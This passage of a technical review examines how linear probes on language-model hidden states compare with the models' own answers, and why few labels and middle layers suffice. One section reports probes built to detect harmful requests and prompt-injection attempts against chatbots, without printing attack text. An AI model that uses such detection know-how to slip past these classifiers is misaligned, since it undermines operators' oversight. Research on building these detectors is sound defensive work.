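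The BBQ results suggest one reason for the large gaps. About half of the BBQ questions don't give enough information to answer, so the correct option is "undetermined". Llama chose that option only 13% to 27% of the time, compared with 38% to 51% for the probes. Park and colleagues suspect that the model leans toward definite answers. But the probe for age stereotypes was trained on 8,832 labelled items, and it could have learned from them how often "undetermined" is correct. The prompts only told the model to choose the correct or best option, and telling it explicitly what to do when information was missing might have narrowed the gap.

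The probe for the model's own choice was often more than 90% accurate, so both the correct option and the chosen one can be decoded from the same hidden state. In the later layers, the two probes' directions were almost at right angles, about as far apart as random directions. The model and the probe for the correct option also tended to disagree more on question sets where this angle was larger. Across eight sets, the rank correlation was 0.98 for Llama and 0.62 for Qwen, though the Qwen figure was not statistically significant.

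Two probes can give related scores even when their weights are almost at right angles, because hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others. Park and colleagues found that their two probes still used moderately similar parts of the hidden states. They also shifted Llama's hidden states towards the option favoured by the probe for the correct answer, which raised the model's own accuracy on TruthfulQA to 73.5%. That probe was trained with the correct answers, so part of the improvement may come from what it learned from them.

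### A gap that calibration doesn't close

In *Decodable but Not Actionable*, Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) found a much larger gap on a task about geometric drawings. They described each drawing as a list of shapes and their measurements. The task was to say which of eight labels, such as parallel, tangent or no constraint, applied to a pair of shapes. They compared the answers of eight models, with 0.5 billion to 9 billion parameters, with those of linear probes on the same 2,000 pairs. They determined each model's answer from its scores for the first token of each label.

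The probes reached macro F1 scores of 0.68 to 0.73, while the models' own answers scored between 0.03 and 0.34. Guessing would give about 0.125. The lowest score came from Mistral 7B, which answered "Coincident" 99.8% of the time.

Calibration should reduce this kind of bias. Calibrating with content-free prompts raised the range of scores for the models' own answers to 0.14–0.38, but in every model they remained at least 0.35 below the probe's score. Adding four examples to the prompt raised Qwen 2.5 3B's score only from 0.09 to 0.14. Liang and colleagues conclude that a preference for certain labels explains only part of the gap.

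However, Liang and colleagues tried only one answer format, in which the model had to complete a line such as "Constraint(E1,E2) =". A fuller question might have produced better answers. The probes also had a lot of training data, with up to 15,000 pairs per label before some were set aside for testing.

### How much comes from the labels?

Like the comparison with GPT-4, these comparisons unfairly favor the probe, because it can learn the annotators' conventions from its labels, while the model's zero-shot answer relies on the prompt alone.

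As a control, Liang and colleagues also trained probes on models with the same design but random parameters, which had learned nothing from text. With labelled examples to learn from, those probes scored between 0.48 and 0.55, higher than any of the trained models' own answers. A probe's large lead over the zero-shot answer is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned to recognise the property.

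A fairer comparison gives the probe and the model the same labels. Liang and colleagues did this for three models, using 400 labelled pairs, 50 for each label. They trained a probe on each unchanged model and separately fine-tuned the model with LoRA to give the right label itself. They also trained gradient-boosted trees, a standard non-linear classifier, on the drawings' measurements without a language model. The table gives macro F1 scores.

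| Model | Own answer, no labels | Probe | Own answer after LoRA | Trees without a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.48 |

When the models are given the same labels as the probe, their own answers are better than the probe's. The probe's lead over the zero-shot answer therefore doesn't show that a probe extracts the information better. The probes also beat the trees, so the trained models' hidden states make the relations easier to learn from a few hundred examples. With far more data, the trees reached about 0.70, so the measurements alone contain enough information for that score.

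Fine-tuning can change a model's hidden states as well as the way it turns them into an answer, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge. The LoRA result therefore can't show that the models already represented the right answers and only needed to learn to output them.

Buckmann and Hill also train PLR-L and PLR-E on the same labelled texts, so the labels alone can't explain why PLR-E is more accurate. But PLR-E has far more freedom to learn the annotators' conventions, since PLR-L can only adjust how it weighs a few logits. PLR-E's lead shows that the rest of the hidden state helps to predict the labels, without showing that the model had worked out the right answer to the question in the prompt and then given a different one.

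On the central banking task, the probe with 100 labels is 15 points more accurate than Llama 2 7B's own answers, but those labels reflect the annotators' detailed guide. Putting the guide in the prompt would help show how much of the gap comes from the model not having the annotators' definitions. If the model's own answers then came close to the probe's accuracy, the original prompt was probably the main problem. If they stayed far behind, the next check would be whether PLR-L could close the gap using only the answer logits.

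## How can a few dozen examples suffice in thousands of dimensions?

A few dozen examples can be enough because hidden states differ mostly along a few shared directions, and in many tasks the classes differ along those directions too. A probe on Llama 2 7B has 4,096 weights, but the ridge penalty makes it rely mainly on those few directions. This explains the results well on simple two-class tasks, but less well on subtler ones.

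### Why a perfect fit means nothing

With so many weights, a probe can fit any labels. One way to fit 100 labelled texts is to look for weights that give every text in the first class a score of 1 and every other text a score of −1. That makes 100 equations with 4,097 unknowns, counting the intercept. Unless some hidden states are exact combinations of others, a solution exists whatever the labels are. Even if someone assigned the labels by tossing a coin, the probe would fit them all, but it would get only about half of any new texts right.

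In 1965, the information theorist Thomas Cover worked out how many points it takes before this stops. Take *N* points with *d* numbers each, in general position, which means that no more of them share a flat surface than any random points would. Of the 2^*N* ways to label them with two classes, a flat boundary can produce

2 × [C(*N* − 1, 0) + C(*N* − 1, 1) + … + C(*N* − 1, *d*)]

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. This covers every labelling as long as *N* is at most *d* + 1, and exactly half of them when *N* is twice that. For Llama 2 7B, the two limits are 4,097 and 8,194 texts. The largest dataset in Buckmann and Hill has 4,838 texts, which left about 3,870 for training. A probe could therefore have fitted almost any labels on any of their training sets, and only its accuracy on other texts is informative.

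### Chance matches in single dimensions

Buckmann and Hill calculate how often a single entry of the hidden state separates the classes by pure luck. Suppose there are *n* texts in each class, and sort all 2*n* by their value on one entry. There are (2*n*)! possible orders. In (*n*!)² of them the whole first class comes before the second, and in another (*n*!)² it comes after. If the entry has nothing to do with the labels, every order is equally likely, so the expected number of entries that separate the classes by chance is

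4,096 × 2(*n*!)² / (2*n*)!

| Texts per class | Entries expected to separate the classes by chance |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1,365 |
| 3 | 410 |
| 5 | 33 |
| 7 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.04 |

With five texts per class, about 33 entries would look like perfect classifiers even if none of them contained any relevant information. With eight texts per class, the number drops below one. But a probe can still overfit by combining entries, because Cover's result means that some combination will fit arbitrary labels on thousands of texts.

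Even so, with ten labels in total, the probe's mean accuracy on new texts was 69%, so something must have kept it from relying on most of the chance matches.

### A few directions hold most of the variation

Buckmann and Hill attribute the probe's success mainly to the strong correlation between the entries. Many rise and fall together from text to text, so the probe doesn't have to pick out the few useful ones.

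They measured this with principal component analysis, which gives the hidden states a new set of axes, called components. The first component points in the direction along which the states vary most, and each later one points in the direction with the most remaining variation, at right angles to those before it. If the states varied equally in all 4,096 directions, the first ten components would account for about 0.2% of the variance, or slightly more in a finite sample. In Llama 2 7B, the first ten account for far more, especially when the text comes with a task prompt.

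| | First component, median (range) | First ten components, median (range) |
|---|---|---|
| With task prompt | 23% (18–56%) | 63% (58–79%) |
| Text only | 10% (8–29%) | 39% (24–50%) |

The prompt probably has this effect because it makes the last hidden state vary mainly with whatever affects the answer.

The ridge penalty makes this concentration helpful because it favors fitting the labels with variation that many entries share. Suppose 100 entries rise and fall together, one unrelated entry separates the training texts by chance, and all 101 vary by the same amount. To change the score by 1 when the entries change by 1, the probe can give each of the 100 entries a weight of 0.01, and the squared weights add up to 0.01. If it uses only the unrelated entry, it needs a weight of 1, so the penalty is 100 times as large.

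The same rule applies to components. If the states have standard deviation *s* along a component, the probe needs a weight of 1/*s* to change the score by 1 over one standard deviation, and that weight adds λ/*s*² to the loss. A probe can still fit coin-toss labels, but only with large weights on directions in which the states barely vary.

### Testing the explanation

If this account is right, a probe should work well on the first few components alone. Buckmann and Hill tested this after reducing every task to two classes, the most common class and all the others combined. With small training sets, probes on a handful of components matched probes on the full hidden state and were sometimes slightly more accurate. With larger training sets, accuracy often peaked at 30 to 50 components. On financial news, a probe on ten components was only 1% less accurate than one on the full hidden state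 when both had plenty of labels.

Buckmann and Hill computed the components from each whole dataset, including the unlabelled and test texts, which gave the components an advantage in these tests. This gave the probe no extra labels, but ten texts alone can define at most nine components, and those would be poor estimates of the whole dataset's components. The result is therefore better evidence of how the hidden states are structured than of what a user could achieve with only ten texts. However, most users have thousands of unlabelled texts to classify and could compute the components from those.

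Next, they rescaled all the components to have equal variance. On some datasets, accuracy had already declined when the probe used many components. After rescaling, the decline started with fewer components and was much steeper. Rescaling lets the probe use a low-variance component with as small a weight as a high-variance one. Most components have little variance and little to do with the labels, so the probe now gives weight to more chance matches. This is good evidence for the explanation, because rescaling keeps all the information and changes only how large a weight the probe needs to use each direction.

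### Sparse probes

The opposite strategy is to look for a few good entries and ignore the rest. Buckmann and Hill tried this by selecting a limited number of entries with the lasso, a form of regression that penalises the absolute size of the weights and sets most of them to exactly zero. They then fitted an unpenalised regression on the selected entries.

With few labels, the lasso was generally less accurate than the ridge probe. This is expected, because with five texts per class, dozens of useless entries can separate the training texts perfectly by chance. With more labels, the lasso often matched the ridge probe or came close, in many cases using fewer than five of the 4,096 entries. Sparse probes did worse without the task prompt.

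When entries are strongly correlated, many different sets of five may work about equally well, and the lasso returns whichever fits the training sample best. Its selection therefore doesn't show that Llama 2 stores sentiment or irony in five particular numbers.

Sparse features may also not correspond to individual entries of a hidden state. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested probes on sparse autoencoder features in 113 two-class tasks, mainly with Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given text. The lists in this study had between 16,000 and a million features, and people can often say what a feature responds to, such as mentions of living rooms. If a class corresponds to one or two such features, a probe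 should need very few labels to find them.

For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues kept the 16 or 128 sparse features whose averages differed most between the classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared this with five ordinary classifiers, including ridge-penalised logistic regression on the hidden states and unpenalised logistic regression on the hidden states' principal components. They then used validation data to choose the best method for each task, once with the sparse-feature classifier among the options and once without it.

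Adding the sparse features did not meaningfully improve average performance at any training size from 2 to 1,024 examples. It didn't help with unbalanced classes either, and when some training labels were wrong, a sparse probe did no better than logistic regression on the hidden states. Either the autoencoders' features match the classes poorly, or the plain hidden state already works well for learning from few labels. In both cases, a user with a few dozen labels has little reason to start with a sparse method.

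### Why the strength of the penalty hardly matters

Although the penalty matters a great deal, Buckmann and Hill found that its strength, λ, doesn't need careful tuning. With both 10 and 100 training texts, accuracy changed little over most of the 100 values of λ they tried, and the smallest value consistently did best.

A few dozen examples can suffice partly because accuracy depends only on which side of the boundary each text falls. Halving all the weights and the intercept makes the probabilities less extreme but leaves every label the same.

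The penalty also changes the boundary's direction, which varies between two sensible extremes. When λ is very large and the classes are equally common, the weights point from one class average towards the other, so the probe behaves like Hidden Calibration, the nearest-average method. When λ is close to zero and the training texts are separable, the probe approaches the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes. *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning* (Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky, 2022) compared these two rules using an image-recognition network and found them about equally accurate up to roughly eight examples per class. With more examples, the widest-gap rule was better. If language models behave similarly, λ should matter little in small samples, and a weak penalty should do better as the number of labels grows.

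The smallest λ was still above zero, so a weak penalty is different from none. Many boundaries separate the training texts, and even a tiny penalty favours the one with the smallest weights. As the best value lay at the edge of the range, a still smaller one might have done slightly better. (The λ that gives the highest accuracy need not give the direction that the model itself uses.)

### Why next-word training produces useful directions

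Low-dimensional variation helps only if the classes differ along those dimensions. Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, offer a reason why training on next-word prediction should make classes linearly separable.

Saunshi and colleagues treat classification as sentence completion, as in prompting. After a film review and the words "This movie is", the word "good" is more likely if the review is favourable, and "boring" if it is unfavourable. A weighted sum of next-word probabilities, with positive weights for some words and negative weights for others, can therefore classify the review. They call a task natural if some such sum, applied to the true next-word probabilities, has a classification loss of at most τ with no weight larger than *B* in absolute value.

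A real model only approximates the true probabilities. Let ε be the amount by which its average prediction loss exceeds the lowest possible. Let γ measure how well the training text covers the task, so that γ is about 0.001 if the task's texts make up a thousandth of the training text. Saunshi and colleagues prove that the best linear classifier on the model's probabilities has a loss of at most

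τ + √(2*B*²ε/γ)

Better language models have a smaller ε and so a lower limit on the loss. The formula also gives one reason task prompts help. If words like "good" and "boring" have a combined probability of 1%, their weights must be around 100 to produce a score of 1. If a prompt raises that probability to 50%, weights of about 2 are enough, and the square-root term becomes 50 times smaller.

The formula gives a weak numerical guarantee. With *B* = 1, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.001, the limit is τ + 4.5, while a classifier that gives every text a score of zero has a loss of 1 or less. The formula assumes the worst case, in which all the model's errors fall on the task's texts. Saunshi and colleagues also prove a tighter version for errors that are spread more evenly.

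To extend the result to hidden states, they first prove a similar limit for the average of the output tokens' vectors, weighted by the model's probabilities. They then show that this average is a linear function of the hidden state if the logarithm of the softmax denominator is a quadratic function of the hidden state. In that case, any linear classifier on the average is also a linear classifier on the hidden state.

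In GPT-2, the quadratic assumption fits well, but the linear relation holds only loosely. Depending on the dataset, the best linear fit left 18% to 39% of the average's squared size unexplained. The table gives the accuracy (%) of linear classifiers on a small GPT-2 model whose hidden states have 768 entries. The last column gives the same model's accuracy after fine-tuning.

| Task | Hidden state | Weighted average of token vectors | Probabilities of up to 30 chosen words | Fine-tuning |
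|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, two classes | 87.5 | 83.3 | 82.6 | 91.4 |
| Sentiment, two classes, with prompt | 89.4 | 87.3 | 85.4 | 92.3 |
| Sentiment, five classes | 49.2 | 43.5 | 44.0 | 50.2 |
| News topics, four classes | 90.7 | 84.6 | 83.8 | 94.5 |
| News topics, four classes, with prompt | 91.1 | 88.2 | 86.1 | 94.4 |

Thirty word probabilities are enough to classify text fairly well, which supports the idea that classification can be treated as sentence completion. But the hidden state does better than the weighted average in every row, which Saunshi and colleagues acknowledge their theory can't explain.

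The theory also doesn't address how many labeled examples are needed. It concerns the best possible linear classifier, and the sentiment classifiers in the table were trained on about 6,900 sentences. At most, the theory explains why a good direction exists. We need a separate argument for why a few examples are enough to find it.

### How the shape of the classes sets the error

Sorscher and colleagues provide such an argument for the nearest-average method. They treat the hidden states of each class as a cloud in the shape of a high-dimensional ellipsoid. With *m* examples per class, the chance of misclassifying a new member of class *a* is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds

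SNR = ½ × [*d*² + (*R*_b²/*R*_a² − 1)/*m*] / √[1/(*Dm*) + *o*_b/*m* + *o*_a]

This keeps only the most important terms of the full result. The symbols stand for four properties of the clouds:

- *d*² is the squared distance between the two class averages, relative to the spread of class *a*.
- *R*_a² and *R*_b² are the total variances of the classes. The class with the larger spread gets more errors when examples are few.
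- *D* is the effective number of dimensions over which class *a* varies. It equals the squared sum of the variances along the cloud's axes, divided by the sum of their squares.
- *o*_a and *o*_b measure how much each class varies along the line between the two averages.

The formula doesn't include the length of the hidden state, so the error would be the same with 4,000 entries or 40,000 if these properties were the same. Sorscher and colleagues confirmed this with the image network, in which *D* was about 35. A classifier that used only about 200 randomly chosen entries of the 2,048 did almost as well as one that used them all.

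For example, two classes might have equal spread, *d*² = 0.25, and no variation along the line between their averages. With *D* = 10 and five examples per class, SNR is 0.88 and the error rate is 19%. With 20 examples per class, SNR doubles to 1.77 and the error rate drops to 4%. Keeping five examples per class but raising *D* to 40 has the same effect. When the cloud varies in many directions, random differences between examples mostly cancel out, so a new text's distance to each average is more predictable.

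The formula predicted errors well on images. Sorscher and colleagues took a network trained on 1,000 categories and tested it on pairs drawn from 1,000 new ones. Accuracy averaged 92.0% with one image of each category and 98.6% with five. The formula also worked on recordings from the visual cortex of macaques. Nobody seems to have tested it on the hidden states of a language model with a task prompt.

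### Few directions or many?

The two explanations can both be true because they concern different kinds of variation. Buckmann and Hill credit variation along few directions, while in the formula more dimensions mean fewer errors. But Buckmann and Hill's components describe all the texts together, including the difference between the classes, whereas *D* describes the spread within one class. A large difference between the classes would concentrate the overall variance in few directions and also make classification easier.

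With the task prompt, the first component holds 23% of the variance, so the effective number of dimensions for all texts together can't exceed 1/0.23², or about 19. Without a prompt, the first component holds 10%, and the limit is 100. So the prompt probably reduces the effective number of dimensions, yet it makes the probe more accurate. If the formula holds for Llama 2, the prompt must move the class averages further apart, relative to the spread within each class, or reduce the variation along the line between them. Kirsanov and colleagues' finding that instructions improve the separation of classes at the last token is consistent with this, but they used a different measure.

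The ridge penalty also helps explain the apparent conflict. Sorscher and colleagues' rule always uses the line between the class averages, while a ridge probe can choose other directions. The probe benefits when the useful directions have high variance and the misleading ones have low variance.

### Where the explanation stops

Concentrated variance is only part of the explanation. The classes also have to differ along the main directions, and for subtle labels they may hardly do so. The first ten components hold at least 58% of the variance on all 17 datasets, but with ten labels in total, the probe's accuracy was 86% on clickbait and only 59% on hate speech and 58% on offensive tweets. The last two remained hard even with 400 labels. How quickly accuracy rises with more labels is therefore a rough guide to how accessible a property is.

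Vision research shows the same pattern. St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2025), in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, trained five-example classifiers on simulated brain responses to images, for about a million pairs of concepts. The classifiers made more errors on pairs with similar meanings. Differences in accuracy between brain regions came mostly from the distance between class averages, while differences across most layers of artificial networks came from the number of dimensions. It is an open question which of the two matters more in a language model.

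Tasks with many classes also need a different explanation. Buckmann and Hill's component tests reduced every task to two classes, whose averages differ along a single line. The averages of 150 classes can differ along as many as 149 directions, more than ten components can capture. Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, give a formula for how many categories a flat boundary can sort into two arbitrary groups. That number falls as each category spreads over more dimensions, so a representation that suits learning from few examples may suit this kind of sorting less well. Probes can still do well with many classes, as they did on the 150 types of digital assistant request, but they had far more labels for that task.

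The penalty makes it hard for a probe to use a relevant direction that has little variance. A component with 0.01% of the variance incurs 2,300 times as much penalty as one with 23% for the same effect on the score. A probe with few labels will largely ignore it, even if it separates the classes perfectly. Rescaling the components would remove this handicap, but it would also let the probe use all the chance matches with little penalty. Adding labels is safer, because evidence for a real direction adds up over the training texts while chance matches become rarer. A better task prompt may also help if it makes the property affect the model's next word, which increases the variation along that direction.

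## Which layers carry the information?

Most layers of a small model contain information that a probe can use, and the best layer is often near the middle or somewhat later. The choice of layer usually changes accuracy by only a few points when there are plenty of labels, but it can matter more when there are few, at least for texts without a task prompt. With a task prompt, the final layer works well, and there is little evidence that another layer would do much better.

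### How a layer sweep works

To compare layers, researchers train a separate probe on each one, which is called a layer sweep. They use the same labelled texts to train every probe and the same held-out texts to test it. The model computes every layer anyway, so it only has to run once per text. With a 24-layer model, researchers save 24 vectors per text and train 24 probes, which adds little computing time.

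### A sweep on safety tasks

*Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models* (Sawtell, Masterman and colleagues, 2024) extended Buckmann and Hill's method to every layer. The two tasks were separating harmful requests from ordinary ones (content safety) and spotting messages that try to make a chatbot depart from its operator's instructions (prompt injection). Each task had 5,000 examples, about two thirds for training and the rest for testing.

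The smallest general-purpose model was Qwen 2.5 0.5B, whose hidden states have 896 numbers. Sawtell and colleagues also used models already fine-tuned for safety work, namely two sizes of Llama Guard 3 and a version of DeBERTa from ProtectAI. They added no task prompt because they wanted the probe to be able to run on hidden states that a chatbot already computes while answering a user.

They call their probe penalised logistic regression, but they used scikit-learn's RidgeClassifier, which fits a least-squares regression to labels coded as 1 and −1. The difference is minor, since this is still a linear classifier with a ridge penalty.

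The table shows how many training examples a probe needed to beat GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model. It also shows the probe's highest score with any number of examples. GPT-4o's F1 score was 0.82 on content safety and 0.92 on prompt injection.

| Task | Model | Layer | Examples needed to beat GPT-4o | Highest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content safety | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 5 of 24 | 15 | 0.95 |
| | | 12 of 24 | 15 | 0.95 |
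| | | 24 of 24 | 35 | 0.95 |
| | Llama Guard 3 1B | 7 of 16 | 55 | 0.96 |
| | | 16 of 16 | 15 | 0.94 |
| | Llama Guard 3 8B | 12 of 32 | 15 | 0.96 |
| | | 32 of 32 | 35 | 0.94 |
| Prompt injection | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 1 of 24 | 900 | 0.96 |
| | | 12 of 24 | 55 | 0.98 |
| | | 24 of 24 | 1,000 | 0.97 |
| | DeBERTa | 10 of 12 | 75 | 0.98 |
| | | 12 of 12 | 2,000 | 0.94 |

(For layer 12 of Llama Guard 3 8B, another table in the paper gives 55 examples instead of 15.)

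The largest differences are on prompt injection, where Qwen's layer 12 needed 55 examples and its final layer needed 1,000. Sawtell and colleagues report that scores usually peaked at about 50% to 75% of the model's depth, although the best layers listed for the two Llama Guard models are at 44% and 38%.

### Reasons for caution

The number of examples needed to beat GPT-4o is an unstable measure. Sawtell and colleagues computed one score per training size, so a lucky sample could push a probe past the threshold early. With 55 examples, layer 12's score on prompt injection rounds to 0.92, the same as GPT-4o's. The final layer's score may have stayed only slightly below that level as the training set grew by hundreds of examples. When each layer uses its best training size, their scores differ by one point.

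The paper also describes no separate validation set for choosing the layer. Sawtell and colleagues identified the best layers from scores on about 1,700 labelled test texts. Someone with only 55 labels could not have found layer 12 that way, so the result depends on more labelled data than those 55 labels.

For content safety, the harmful texts came from SALAD, a safety benchmark, and the ordinary ones from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations. A probe could therefore score well by recognising the style of each collection. GPT-4o had not learned from these labels, so it couldn't benefit in the same way.

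A probe on Qwen's first layer scored 0.96 on prompt injection, well above GPT-4o. The model has done very little processing by that layer, so simple features of the wording are probably enough to classify most of this dataset.

Sawtell and colleagues also divided the harmful requests into 65 types, which makes 66 classes with the ordinary texts. Qwen's layer 12 scored 0.45 with 35 examples, just above GPT-4o's 0.44. Both scores are low. The score weights each class by its size, and half the texts are ordinary, so a classifier that recognised all of those but got every type of harm wrong could score 0.50. No layer was clearly best on this 66-class task. With more examples, Qwen's final layer reached 0.73 and layer 12 reached 0.72.

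### Sweeps on other tasks

Middle layers also tend to do best in larger studies, but the reported gains differ. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer of several models on 32 tasks. In nearly every task, some earlier layer beat the final one, with average gains of 2 to 16 percentage points, and the best layer was often near the middle. But the tasks included clustering and ranking texts, which typically use distances between vectors. A trained probe can learn to ignore irrelevant directions, so it may gain less from a better layer.

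*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller gains with probes. The study tested nine models on 24 classification tasks in 31 languages, averaging the hidden states over each text's tokens. The table gives mean accuracy (%) at the final layer and at 60% of the model's depth.

| Model | Final layer | 60% depth | 60% depth, normalised |
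|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.5 | 56.1 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.6 | 56.7 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6 | 58.3 | 61.1 |
| Llama 3 1B | 56.6 | 55.5 | 58.6 |
| Llama 3 3B | 58.9 | 59.7 | 61.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.9 | 61.3 | 62.3 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 59.1 | 59.3 | 61.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9 | 61.7 | 63.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5 | 62.6 | 64.2 |

Moving to 60% depth raises accuracy by half a point on average but lowers it for one model. The average gain rises to 2.4 points in the last column, which uses a rescaled copy of the hidden state that the model computes inside each layer just before the feedforward step. Rescaling improved accuracy throughout the network, so most of that gain seems to come from the rescaling rather than the depth.

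Odonnat and colleagues recommend always using the rescaled state at 60% depth, which avoids a search over layers. However, they chose 60% after seeing where the same models did best on the same tasks, so the gain may be smaller on other models or tasks.

In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) also found that middle layers did best. They trained probes on six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters to tell ordinary sentences from scrambled ones. They chose the layer using separate scrambled sentences and tested the probes on grammar benchmarks written by people, so choosing the layer on the test data can't explain their results.

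The best depth for a probe varies by model. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters to predict which of two answers GPT-4 rated higher in the UltraFeedback dataset. Accuracy peaked before the middle layers in some cases and after them in others. In *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025), accuracy at identifying the task in a text rose through to the final layers of GPT-2 and GPT-2 medium, reaching almost 90% in GPT-2 medium.

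### Why middle layers might work better

In the first layers, the last token's hidden state probably contains little information from the rest of the text, so accuracy should rise with depth at first. It is harder to explain why accuracy sometimes falls again in later layers.

The usual explanation is that the last layers prepare the model's prediction of the next token. If a harmful request ends in a full stop, for example, the next token may start another sentence. Whether the request is harmful affects that prediction only slightly, so the last layers may shrink the difference between harmful and harmless texts relative to other differences between texts.

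This could also explain why the choice of layer matters most with few labels. A ridge probe needs many examples to use directions in which the hidden states vary little, so the final layer would catch up only with more labels, as it did on prompt injection. Sawtell and colleagues did not measure this variation, so the explanation is untested.

Skean and colleagues offer a related account based on compression. They measured how widely a text's token vectors spread over different directions. If *p*ᵢ is the share of the vectors' total squared length along direction *i*, the entropy is

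−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

Entropy is zero if one direction holds everything, and ln 4 (about 1.39) if four directions share it equally. In Pythia, a family of open models that predict the next token, entropy drops sharply in the middle layers. Skean and colleagues argue that these layers discard noise but keep what matters for other tasks. In one Pythia model, entropy and related measures tracked accuracy across layers, but many other things also change with depth, so this is weak evidence about the cause.

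Results from image models support the idea that the training objective affects which layers work best. In Skean and colleagues' tests, the middle layers did best in AIM, a model trained to predict the next patch of an image. Four image models with other objectives improved up to the final layer. But Odonnat and colleagues cite studies that found the best layers before the end in other kinds of image model too.

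Odonnat and colleagues also fine-tuned an image model on the data they were probing. Before fine-tuning, probe accuracy peaked in the middle layers if this data differed a lot from the original training data. Afterwards, accuracy rose steadily towards the final layers. We would expect this if the last layers adapt to the output the model is trained to produce.

### What a task prompt changes

If a task prompt asks whether a request is harmful, the final layers need information about harmfulness to score "Yes" and "No". A probe on the final layer may therefore work poorly without a task prompt but well with one.

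Buckmann and Hill's results are consistent with this, because their probes on the final layer matched GPT-4 on average with about 100 labels. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (Mantha, 2026) compares layers after a prompt more directly. Mantha trained small non-linear networks on the hidden states of Granite-4.2-3B to match exam questions with answers. When each question was followed by "Answer:", accuracy was 47.1% with the final layer, 37.0% with the middle layer, and 46.5% with the final layer combined with the one at 75% depth. However, training on the middle layer failed completely with another prompt, so the 37.0% may partly reflect a training problem.

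*Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of an interaction. The researchers trained probes on 16 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to predict facts about a word's spelling, such as its last letter. One prompt asked for the letter, and another only mentioned the word in a neutral sentence.

Asking the question made the answer easier to decode from the last token. For four of the tasks, this benefit grew with model size only in the second half of the network. When the task was to identify a word's last letter, about 70% of the benefit depended on asking for that particular property, and asking about another feature of the word's spelling contributed only 8%. So the question's relevance matters here, which earlier studies of prompts for text classification left unclear.

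Inside a model, vague and specific prompts also seem to differ mainly in the final layers. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared short templates with full instructions on Llama models. Its probes showed only marginal differences, mostly in those layers.

The claim that a task prompt makes the final layer a better choice for few-shot text classification is still an inference. A direct test would run the same layer sweep with and without the prompt, using the same few dozen labels. If the inference is right, the prompt should improve classification more at the final layer than at the middle ones.

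The effect of instructions isn't confined to the last layers. Kirsanov and colleagues found that instructions helped to separate the classes from about the eighth of 32 layers onwards. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), probes after a task prompt reached an F1 score of about 0.75 by layer 10 and peaked at 0.79 in layer 18. In *ReverseEOL* (2026), which used prompts that ask for a summary of the text, the second-to-last layer was usually best or nearly so, and the last was consistently worse. That study measured the similarity of texts directly from their vectors, without a probe, so the last layer's disadvantage may be smaller for a trained classifier.

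The evidence from models fine-tuned for safety is also mixed. Llama Guard is trained to output a safety verdict, so its final layer should be useful without an added question. This is true of the 1B model, whose final layer needed the fewest examples, but not of the 8B model. DeBERTa's final layer did worst of all, perhaps because its training used a different definition of prompt injection.

### The last token or an average

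A probe can use the last token's hidden state or the average of all tokens' hidden states. The average includes clues from the whole text even in early layers, before attention has collected them in the last token. But it also includes the states of early tokens, which contain no information about the text after them.

In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026), the last token and the average over tokens worked about equally well in early layers when the probe used the direction between the class averages, with an AUC of 0.60 to 0.65. In deeper layers, the last token was generally better, with an AUC of about 0.80. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares the last token with the average over tokens and with the highest score of any token. The last token was significantly better in eight of 12 comparisons and never significantly worse. Averaging over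 tokens did slightly better on sentiment, where clues are often spread over several words, but this could have been chance.

The best layer also depends on whether the probe reads an average over tokens or a single token. *Reading Between the Layers* (Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) compares layers in 25 models, mostly older ones that read text in both directions, such as BERT. With averages, the best layer was in the first third of the network in 61% of runs. With BERT's special first token, it was in the last third in 67% of runs. A rule based on averages, like Odonnat and colleagues' 60%, may therefore not suit a probe on the last token.

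### Choosing a layer fairly

Reporting the best test score from a sweep makes a probe look better than it is. Suppose a researcher tests 24 probes, each with a true accuracy of 80%, on separate sets of 100 texts. The best one would score about 88% by chance alone. In a real sweep, the probes classify the same texts and make many of the same mistakes, so the bias is smaller. Acharya and colleagues measured it at 0.1 to 1.9 points in their data.

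The remedy is to choose the layer without using the test texts. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) reports the best layer based on its test scores, but recommends that anyone deploying a probe choose the layer on a small, separate set of labelled examples. If labels are scarce, researchers can use cross-validation instead, provided they choose the layer again for each test group using only the other texts.

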